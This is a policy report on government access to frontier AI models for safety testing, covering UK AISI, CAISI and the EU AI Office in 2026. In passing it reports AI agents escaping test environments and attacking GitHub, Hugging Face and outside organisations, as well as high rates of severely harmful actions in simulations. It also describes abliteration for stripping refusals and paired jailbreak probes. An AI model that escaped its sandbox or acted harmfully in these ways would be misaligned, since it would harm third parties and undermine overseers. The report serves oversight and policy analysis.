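Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, call on-site testing the best option but "currently unfeasible", because AI has no international authority to carry out inspections and governments might suspect foreign inspectors of spying. These obstacles apply to compulsory inspections, and they accept that voluntary visits are already possible. A British team could visit an American company that invited it, if the US government did not object.

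On-site testing gives the deepest view of the model, but it limits which tests a government body can bring. AISI would be unwilling to put classified questions on a company's machines, and its staff might hold back their best unpublished tests if the developer could watch. They would also have to work without most of their own tools and colleagues. RUSI's list of security measures does not include on-site testing, perhaps because the list focuses on remote access.

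De facto white-box access would let testers study a model's internals remotely without receiving the weights. In one version, described by Casper and colleagues, testers write and debug their experiments on a mock model to which they have full access, and the developer then runs them on the real one. This would suit experiments planned in advance, but it would slow testers down whenever a result prompted a new experiment. The developer would also have to block some experiments, such as multiplying the weights by certain activations, because the results could reveal enough to reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest a formal process for settling disputes over blocked requests, since a developer could otherwise cite security to avoid an awkward test.

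A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a computer's hardware where the machine's operator cannot see the data or calculations. The developer could load its weights there and AISI could load its questions, without either seeing the other's secrets. Tlaie and Farrell thought this the most promising technical solution, but said in 2025 that nobody knew whether it would work for models with billions of parameters. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that such tools still had to become more efficient for very large calculations. Another method, which runs calculations on encrypted data, was much further from ready.

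At present, testers who used such hardware would probably have to settle for smaller or slower experiments. Hurel and colleagues also recommend "no-export environments", which stop testers from taking data out and would make investigations like the Mythos 5 one much harder. AISI published its follow-up almost three months after the incident and relied on complete transcripts, including the model's raw reasoning. If AISI had been allowed to keep only a table of scores, it might not have had the evidence to explain them.

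Vetting and contracts restrict testers' access less than other safeguards do. A developer can require background checks, secrecy agreements and accounts that expire automatically, and still let approved testers see everything. During the Mythos 5 investigation, a few researchers at AISI and Anthropic worked with the full transcripts while a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed. All the published results came from the full transcripts.

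Expiry dates can reduce the depth of access, though. Testers need lasting access to the same version of a model to repeat an experiment or investigate something they noticed later. A developer could keep the version available and reopen the account on request, but the tester would need the developer's permission again.

Fine-tuning may be the easiest kind of deeper access to expand. OpenAI has already let customers fine-tune some of its models without giving them the weights. To extend this to a state testing body, OpenAI would need to include unreleased models, relax its filters on training data, and keep the altered copies on a separate system that only vetted staff could use.

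## What happened when access was withheld in 2026?

In April 2026 AISI published test results for Anthropic's most powerful model within days of its announcement. In September Anthropic released a successor without giving it to AISI, and the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to temporarily withhold their new models from British testers. The White House reportedly withdrew that request in October.

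### Early access and a sudden ban

The April model was Mythos Preview, which has exceptional hacking skills. It was the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, and succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. On 15 April, ministers cited AISI's tests in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), warning companies that AI could now do hacking work that once took rare expertise.

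AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview in May. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. No model had solved Cooling Tower before.

Anthropic's next models were Fable 5, for general use, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer restrictions for approved users. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" that had access to both models before release, according to the transcript on the website Westminster Brief.

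By the time of that debate, Anthropic had switched both models off. On 12 June, three days after it launched Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered it to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national", according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic shut everyone out within hours because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). The letter also reports that the Commerce Department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June.

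The wording quoted by RUSI makes no exception for allied governments, so the order presumably covered AISI's British staff. They had already done their pre-release tests, which limited the damage. They had Mythos 5 by 25 July at the latest, when they began the cyber tests that led to the GitHub incident. But the order showed that the US government could cut off AISI's access to a model even if the developer wanted to share it. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* reports that on 7 July the House of Commons science committee cited the American restrictions as evidence that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technology.

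### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. They share an underlying model, but vetted users of Mythos 5.1 can do sensitive cyber and biology work that Fable 5.1 blocks, as Ticong (2026) explains in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to AISI before release, although it had given the model to comparable American organisations. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic had said at launch that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of US organisations". Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, also quotes the company as saying it was working with the US government to give other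 partners, at home and abroad, access as quickly as possible.

British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies. In public, the government avoided criticising Anthropic and pointed out that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, gave his own account in a letter that month to the Commons Business and Trade Committee. Relations with the committee were already strained. Its chair had complained in a letter of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), that AISI had left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months and then offered a date when MPs would be away.

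De Zoete acknowledged that AISI did not have Mythos 5.1. According to The Indian Express, he wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had it. He added that AISI still had pre-release access to some of the world's most capable models, including GPT-6 Astra. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes him as saying that AISI's relationships let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps".

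That is a lower standard than testing every important model. If AISI sees each large advance from at least one company, missing an update from another may not matter much. But AISI has to test an update to know whether it is a large advance. De Zoete's explanation also left open whether Anthropic or the US government had decided to keep the model in the country.

### The White House request and its reversal

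On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from British testers until US authorities had reviewed them. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA. A British official then confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appeared in Business Standard.

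Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. It was one of two White House offices that had asked OpenAI in June to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

The senior official said the White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. This makes sense as a reason for a short delay, because a model that finds security flaws is most dangerous before anyone has fixed them. It is less clear why testing by AISI would add much to the danger, since AISI normally tests a closed model on the developer's servers, and early access doesn't give Britain a copy of the model. But an agent had attacked a real software project from AISI's systems only two months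 earlier, and American officials may have had that in mind.

The official also told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra seems to contradict this, unless US officials had finished reviewing Astra before OpenAI gave it to AISI. OpenAI has said it submitted Astra for American review.

A request to wait can have the same effect as a refusal. The June executive order lets the US government have a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it. If AISI has to wait until that review ends and the developer launches immediately afterwards, AISI has no time to test the model before launch.

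On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give AISI early access. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credits lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, for the reversal.

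Narayan announced the next day that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". This was weaker confirmation than it sounded, because Gemini 4 Argon is a Google model, while Politico had reported a request to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Narayan did not name the other models. Ministers had also never confirmed that AISI had lost access to any model other than Mythos 5.1, so they could not easily announce that access to others had been restored.

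Better evidence came in November, when AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on its Zero Energy network. OpenAI was therefore sharing unreleased models with AISI again within about a month of the reported reversal. The best evidence for Anthropic is AISI's October study of the GitHub incident, which covered Opus 5.5 and used the model's full reasoning. But Anthropic had already released Opus 5.5 by then, so the study does not show that pre-release access had resumed.

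### Who decided?

A testing body can lose access because the developer chooses not to share a model, because the developer's home government intervenes, or because someone stops testing for safety reasons. Britain would need a different response to each, and could try to persuade the company, lobby the foreign government, or improve the security of its own tests.

The US government was clearly responsible in June, when it issued a binding order. In late September it only made a request, but companies had reason to take it seriously. Anthropic's models had already been shut down once that summer. By August the administration was also deciding which organisations could join Anthropic's and OpenAI's trusted-partner programmes, according to CNBC's sources, cited in TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House called participation voluntary.

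Who kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI is less clear. LBC says Anthropic withheld it because of the White House request. Mint says only that Anthropic "appears to have followed the request", and TNW reported in September that the company had given no public explanation. The official's remark about a standing policy and Anthropic's statement that it was working with the government to widen access both support LBC's version.

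However, Ticong points out that AISI was able to test Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had also restricted that model to selected American organisations after a US review. A limit to US users therefore didn't automatically exclude AISI. Something had changed by September, possibly the government's instructions or Anthropic's willingness to take risks.

These explanations overlap. RUSI argues that a company negotiating alone has little power to resist the US government, particularly one in the position of Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year. Such a company might withhold a model from foreign testers without being asked. To the British government this would look like the company's own choice, but ministers would still have to resolve it with the US government.

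A safety pause is the least likely explanation for why access to Mythos 5.1 was withheld. Anthropic did halt external cyber evaluations from 23 July, while it reviewed tests in which its models had reached real systems. But Ticong describes the halt as covering only "some" evaluations, and it did not stop AISI's tests at first. AISI began the tests that led to the GitHub incident on 25 July and stopped them itself on 28 July.

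A general pause also would not explain why comparable American organisations received Mythos 5.1. Anthropic might have had doubts about AISI specifically, since in September it was still reviewing the transcripts of AISI's incident. That would fit the timing, but Anthropic has not given it as a reason, and according to de Zoete, nobody outside the United States had the model, not just AISI.

### How Europe fared

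European authorities lacked early access to Mythos Preview in April, when AISI was already publishing results on it. Anthropic announced wider access on 2 June, which RUSI interprets partly as an attempt to make amends with European organisations. Ten days later, the Commerce Department's order cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's newer models.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, according to TNW. Britain's AISI had tested the same model before its release in June. Neither ENISA nor AISI had Mythos 5.1, so Britain's closer relationship with Anthropic made no difference for that model.

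One reason for the gap may be that AISI cannot demand access or punish companies, so they take less legal risk by showing it an unfinished model. RUSI says developers are reluctant to give the EU AI Office access because it is a regulator, even though the AI Act allows it to demand access. However, ENISA still waited months, and it isn't the regulator for AI models. Britain's head start with the companies in 2023 and AISI's larger technical staff probably also helped.

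### What AISI missed

AISI is known to have missed only one model before release. The table sets out the position for the main models since June.

| Model | Release | Did AISI have it before release? | Later testing by AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June | Yes | Mythos 5, from 25 July |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No | Not confirmed |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Unclear | Yes, with results on 23 October |
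| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Unclear | Not confirmed |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Announced 30 September | Unclear | Under way by 12 October |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | After AISI's tests in November | Yes | Not confirmed |

Kelly counts the late-September releases as the second time Anthropic declined to submit a model. That may be right, but Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna had already been out for two days when Politico published its story. The White House may have made its request early enough to affect them, or it may have meant later models.

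Once a company puts a model on general sale, AISI can test it like any other customer. From 1 September, for example, AISI could have tried to get around Fable 5.1's safeguards. But it could not have measured everything the underlying model can do, because Fable 5.1 blocks much of the work needed to measure it. AISI needed Mythos 5.1 or a special version of Fable 5.1 for those tests, and only Anthropic could supply either.

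The gap was awkward because the previous model, Mythos 5, had behaved badly in AISI's July tests. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of its simulated runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. This is a large improvement, but the figures are Anthropic's own, and AISI, which had exposed the problem, could not check them before release.

If AISI received Mythos 5.1 as soon as Narayan made his announcement, it got the model 41 days after release. AISI published its Opus 5.5 results 31 days after that model's release. A month's delay does little harm to research into why models misbehave, and AISI's findings on Opus 5.5 were among the most interesting in its October study. Such a delay matters more for a warning about a new hacking ability. In April, the government could advise businesses within about a week because AISI already had its own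 results.

Later testing also can't change what a company does before launch. Ticong notes that a developer can still alter its safeguards before release, as Anthropic had done after earlier tests by government researchers. But pre-release testing does not guarantee a fix. In the June debate, a member of the House of Lords said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards on Fable 5 and Mythos before launch, including one that could reveal how to make dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister did not dispute this.

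The delay also did less harm than it might have done, because Mythos 5.1 went only to vetted organisations.

### Interruption or lasting weakness?

There is a fairly strong case that this was a brief interruption. Only 17 days passed between the first report of the White House request and the report of its reversal. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra shortly before, was testing Gemini 4 Argon by 12 October, and had access to GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. British officials played down the effect throughout and said they were working closely with their American counterparts.

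The United States also has practical reasons to keep AISI involved. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If AISI finds a flaw in an American model before release, the company can fix it, which also benefits American customers.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, does not expect that reasoning to prevail. TNW quotes him as calling the Mythos 5.1 decision "just the start of what is to come" and describing any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years as "unserious". He thinks Washington increasingly treats its AI lead as a security asset and could come to see a British-led network of testing institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

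The October reversal counts against the strongest form of McBride's prediction, at least for now. If the US government had firmly decided to keep the best American models from foreign testers, a British minister's lobbying probably would not have reversed that decision in less than three weeks. But the reversal also shows that AISI's access has little protection. A few officials stopped and restored it without publishing a rule, and they could stop it again the same way.

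Narayan came close to conceding this on 12 October, when he said that a country using other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", although he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which had received de Zoete's letter, was less confident. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, five weeks after access had reportedly resumed, it concluded that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release" and listed the lack of a legal power to obtain models among ten critical gaps in Britain's safeguards.

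The MPs' view describes AISI's position more convincingly, even though the interruption was short. Developers went back to sharing models because Washington allowed it, and nothing public obliges the developers or Washington to continue. AISI is also most likely to be excluded from the models it most needs to see. American officials will want to be the first to examine a model with unusual hacking skills, and its developer will hesitate to send it abroad without their approval.

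## What can a government test without a developer's permission?

A testing body that loses early access can still download open-weight models and buy access to closed models once developers put them on sale. Testers have almost complete freedom with a downloaded model, but the best open models are months behind the best closed ones. Buying access gets them a current model, but its safeguards are on and the developer controls the servers.

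### How far behind are open models?

In July 2026 AISI published its first estimate of how far open models trail closed ones in hacking skill. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4 Pro from DeepSeek.

Staff gave both models 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and breaking into websites. The easiest 18 suited someone with technical training but little experience of cyber security, and the hardest 8 needed ten or more years of experience in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Because a token limit this low can hide what a model is able to do, AISI also ran its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens. The same closed models were still the closest match.

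AISI also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, a 32-step network attack, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5. DeepSeek's model did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

AISI concluded from these results that the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind. In its unpublished tests of models from early and mid-2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

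AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. Staff made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The results cover only cyber skills.

GLM-5.2 matched closed models from before April 2026. That month, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will match those jumps as quickly.

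### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI has tested several Chinese open-weight models. In April 2026 it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the scores with a method examiners use to compare students who have answered different questions. CAISI gave each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumed that the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time.

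On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek's model scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving. CAISI rated DeepSeek's model as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about 8 months earlier.

DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of only about two months. CAISI's estimate is more convincing because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and included private tests that DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained on. On PortBench, a private test of translating software from one programming language to another, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

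CAISI then tested GLM-5.2, finishing on 8 July, about three weeks after the model's release, according to the summary by CAISI (2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on cloud servers that CAISI controlled. They did not use Z.ai's service, so Z.ai did not see the questions. They also reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to make sure that a set-up mistake was not making the model look weak.

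GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests. But it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building a working attack on a web browser's code. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

The newest evaluation is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the two bodies published on 23 July, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched the model, and updated in August. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the attack in The Last Ones on average and finished it in one of ten runs. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps.

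Moonshot had not yet published Kimi K3's weights when UK AISI and CAISI first released their assessment of the model. They write that the way it was hosted limited them to a selection of their cyber tests. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability therefore rests on a single benchmark. Until a developer publishes the weights, testers of an "open" model face many of the same limits as testers of a closed one.

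The table compares the estimates for the two models that both governments tested separately.

| Open model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all fields | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
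| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, The Last Ones | below Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, all fields | GPT-5 | 8 months |

### What testers can do with the weights

Testers who have the weights and enough chips can repeat a test as often as they like. Repeats can be cheap. AISI calculates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A hundred runs with DeepSeek's model would cost $119, and if all of them failed, testers could be 95% confident that the true success rate was below about 3%. A short test window or a low rate limit might allow only a few runs of a closed model.

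Testers can also examine the model's internals. AISI says that some of the work of its Model Transparency team requires a model's weights.

Government testers can also train an open-weight model further. AISI fine-tuned open-weight protein models to see whether filtering their training data would still work as a safeguard afterward. To do the same with a closed model, AISI would have had to ask the developer for permission to undo its safety work.

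CAISI made less use of this freedom with GLM-5.2, which it tested with the trained refusals intact. It did not try "abliteration", a technique that finds the pattern in a model's activations that is linked to refusing and edits the weights to remove it. Leaving the refusals in probably made little difference to the hacking results, since GLM-5.2 did not refuse to build attacks. It matters more in biology, where the model refused some questions. A criminal with the weights could remove those refusals, so CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

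Testers who download a model can also decide what to publish without its developer's agreement. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

A testing body's own government can still restrict what it publishes. Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter about the reported June order to CAISI. That order evidently did not block everything, because the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 results came out in July. But in August, Representative Ro Khanna asked why CAISI no longer published information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2026). CAISI had warned about censorship in an earlier evaluation (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings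 and Risks*).

### Can open models stand in for closed ones?

If open models are equivalent to closed models from several months earlier, a government could study today's open models to learn what closed ones could do back then. It could then estimate what closed models can do now from how fast they have been improving.

This idea has some basis. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese and American companies largely use the same internet text for pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training. Some Chinese developers may also copy American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of this in September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes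 much of China's apparent progress to abilities extracted from American models.

The lag is also measurable, and different groups get fairly similar results for hacking. The research group Epoch estimates it at 6 to 7 months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*), which is within AISI's range.

However, models that share pre-training data may grow less alike as companies use a larger share of their computing power for post-training, the later stages that shape a model's skills and behaviour. Companies differ more in post-training than in pre-training. Qian cites an estimate that post-training will take up 55% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing power by late 2026, up from about 5% in early 2024.

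The lag also varies widely by skill. GLM-5.2 slightly outscored Opus 4.8 on two of CAISI's three mathematics tests, although these tests are now so easy for leading models that they could hide a real gap. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known software flaw into an attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%. CAISI's method combines each model's results across skills into one number, so a government that relied on that number could badly misjudge a particular danger.

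How far Kimi K3 lags behind the best closed models depends on the test, even within hacking. It completed The Last Ones about three months after Mythos Preview did, though less reliably. But in all 41 ExploitBench tasks, it failed to run code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious kind of attack. The best closed models succeeded in 20 tasks on average.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this weakness. This is plausible because a company can't easily copy attack skills from a model whose filters block requests for attacks. If so, open models would be furthest behind in the skills that governments worry about most.

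Some private tests suggest a smaller lag, or none. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of planted website flaws per run, more than any of the five closed models tested. But the security company that ran the test used its own attack software and included no Anthropic models. In another test, by the company Vals, DeepSeek's model completed 73% of network-hacking tasks, against 81% for an OpenAI model reserved for trusted partners, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. These results make a single figure for the lag even less useful.

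Analysts also disagree about how the gap between Chinese and American models is changing. CAISI reported in May that it was widening, while the testing company Artificial Analysis found it roughly constant, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. AISI found a narrowing gap in hacking.

Open models are even less useful for predicting a closed model's safeguards or behaviour. Testers can't learn about Anthropic's filters from GLM-5.2's refusals, because those filters run separately from the model. Models from the same company can also behave very differently, as Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5 did in AISI's study of the GitHub attack. AISI could not have predicted either model's behaviour by testing a Chinese model.

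Even an open model that was a perfect stand-in for a closed one would come too late to affect the closed model's release. If AISI had been able to test only open models, it would not have seen a model complete The Last Ones until July. The government would have had to delay its April warning to businesses by about three months or base it on Anthropic's own claims.

Measuring the lag also requires access to closed models. In its evaluation of GLM-5.2, CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their filters disabled, which the public can't do. Without the developers' cooperation, CAISI might have mistaken blocked requests for a lack of skill and underestimated the lag. If testers lost this access, their last estimate would still be useful for a while, but they would have no good way to update it.

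AISI instead uses the lag to predict what open models will be able to do, based on what closed models can do now. When a closed model gains a dangerous skill, defenders have perhaps 4 to 7 months before anyone can download a model with the same skill and no effective safeguards. This is a better use of the comparison, but it requires AISI to see the closed model early. Open models are still valuable for developing new testing methods, and they also need testing because criminals can use them.

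### Buying access after release

Testers can buy access to a closed model only if the developer sells it to them and the US government allows the sale. The first condition ruled out Mythos 5.1. In June, the US government briefly disallowed sales of access to Anthropic's newest models.

Ordinary access is suitable for testing the safeguards of a model on general sale, because testers need to attack the version that customers use. CAISI tested the safeguards of American models in the configuration available to the public. But these safeguards interfere with capability tests, as Fable 5.1's would have done.

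A developer's terms of use may also forbid the tests. CAISI's cyber safeguard test has 30 malicious requests and 30 publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. Pairing every request with every trick would take 900 messages that look like a criminal's. A developer's monitoring system should detect this and might close the account. OpenAI expected that an ordinary user who tried to develop AISI's attack on GPT-5 would have their account closed.

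A government could open accounts under false names, but the developer could still detect the pattern of use. Being caught breaking the terms of service would also damage the trust that AISI relies on for early access.

Customers also see less of how a model reaches its answers. Many developers hide the raw reasoning or show only a summary. AISI relied on raw reasoning for part of its Mythos 5 investigation.

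Developers can also change a closed model or its filters without telling customers. If an attack works on Monday and fails on Friday, testers may not know whether the developer patched the flaw or the attack is unreliable. A fixed version of the model would help, but the developer could still change the filters around it or withdraw it before the testers had finished. Downloaded weights stay the same unless the testers change them.

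Government testers get exemptions from some of these limits. Developers let CAISI test the closed models in its GLM-5.2 evaluation without their usual filters, even though those models had already launched, at least to selected users. But neither the British memoranda nor NIST's announcement of its agreements describes a standing exemption from terms of use or account bans. Private contracts may include one, but it would still depend on the developer's consent.

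## Would a legal power to demand access remove the dependence?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers that sell models in the European Union, order them to give its testers access, and fine them if they don't comply. Britain and the United States still rely on developers' consent. The Commission's powers go well beyond any terms that AISI or CAISI is known to have negotiated, but four months after they took effect, the Commission had used only the mildest of them.

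### What the Commission can demand

The powers come from the EU's AI Act and cover general-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT, which can do many different tasks. The AI Office exercises these powers for the Commission. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three, each more severe than the last.

The AI Office normally starts by asking for information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, a page in its online guide to the Act, the Commission may ask for the technical documentation developers must keep and anything else it needs to check compliance. It must give the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may reply on the developer's behalf, but the company remains responsible for anything they leave out.

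The AI Office can also test the model, and the European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for doing so. The first is that a developer's documents are not enough to show whether it complies with the Act. The second is to investigate a "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, and here the AI Office doesn't have to ask for documents first. A formal alert from the Commission's scientific panel is one likely reason to start such an investigation. On either ground, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then run the evaluation itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. The developer must provide access through an interface or other technical means, including source code.

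The European Commission adopted detailed rules on this access in July 2026, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. The table lists these rules alongside difficulties that testers face when they depend on consent.

| Difficulty under voluntary access | What the Commission can require |
|---|---|
| The tester sees only inputs and outputs | Weights, source code, the servers that host the model, and anything else the developer's own employees can use |
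| Rate limits are too low | A minimum speed and volume of output |
| The developer can watch the tests | No logging of the Commission's use, where this is necessary to protect the evaluation |
| Safeguards hide what the model can do | Access without constraints that "materially impede" the evaluation |
| The developer decides when testing starts | A deadline for providing access |

AISI had to bargain for unlogged tests in 2023, and each company decides how many agents AISI can run at once. The Commission could settle both in a single decision. The regulation does not mention fine-tuning by name, but a team with the weights could train the model further. It is less clear whether a developer without a helpful-only version would have to make one. The access must also be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so a developer could argue that a test of its filters doesn't require its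 weights.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. In an emergency, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if it has initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act.

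Developers can object at several points. They can argue that an appointed expert is unqualified or too close to a competitor, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on that basis only if the developer proves its case "manifestly and unequivocally". Nothing in the regulation pauses the evaluation while the Commission considers the objection. Developers can also ask for more time. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings, show it the documents behind them, and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The developer can then go to the EU's courts.

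### Does the power cover unreleased models?

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Some lawyers disagree because the Act exempts research and testing that take place before a model goes on the market, which they say puts a developer's own tests out of the Commission's reach (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the same question about models that escape from a test environment. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026).

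The exemption may matter little for a model already on sale in Europe, since the AI Office could evaluate that model even if it misbehaved only in an internal test. On the lawyers' reading, the AI Office, much like AISI, could test a model before release only if the developer agreed. Even on the Commission's reading, Article 92 would not create routine testing before release, because the AI Office needs grounds for each evaluation and developers do not have to submit every new model and wait for approval.

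The Act leaves most routine testing to developers and the outside evaluators they bring in. Virkkunen told reporters that companies with very capable models have to use outside experts to test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Companies that don't sign must comply in some other way.

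The code's benchmark of 20 business days would help outside evaluators get enough time, but the code doesn't define "appropriate" access, so evaluators have to negotiate with the developer over weights, safeguards and raw reasoning. A developer could also meet the requirement by bringing in a private company, without showing the model to a state testing body.

### The first four months

The Commission was already discussing the summer's hacking incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic the day before its powers took effect, according to ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. An Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations.

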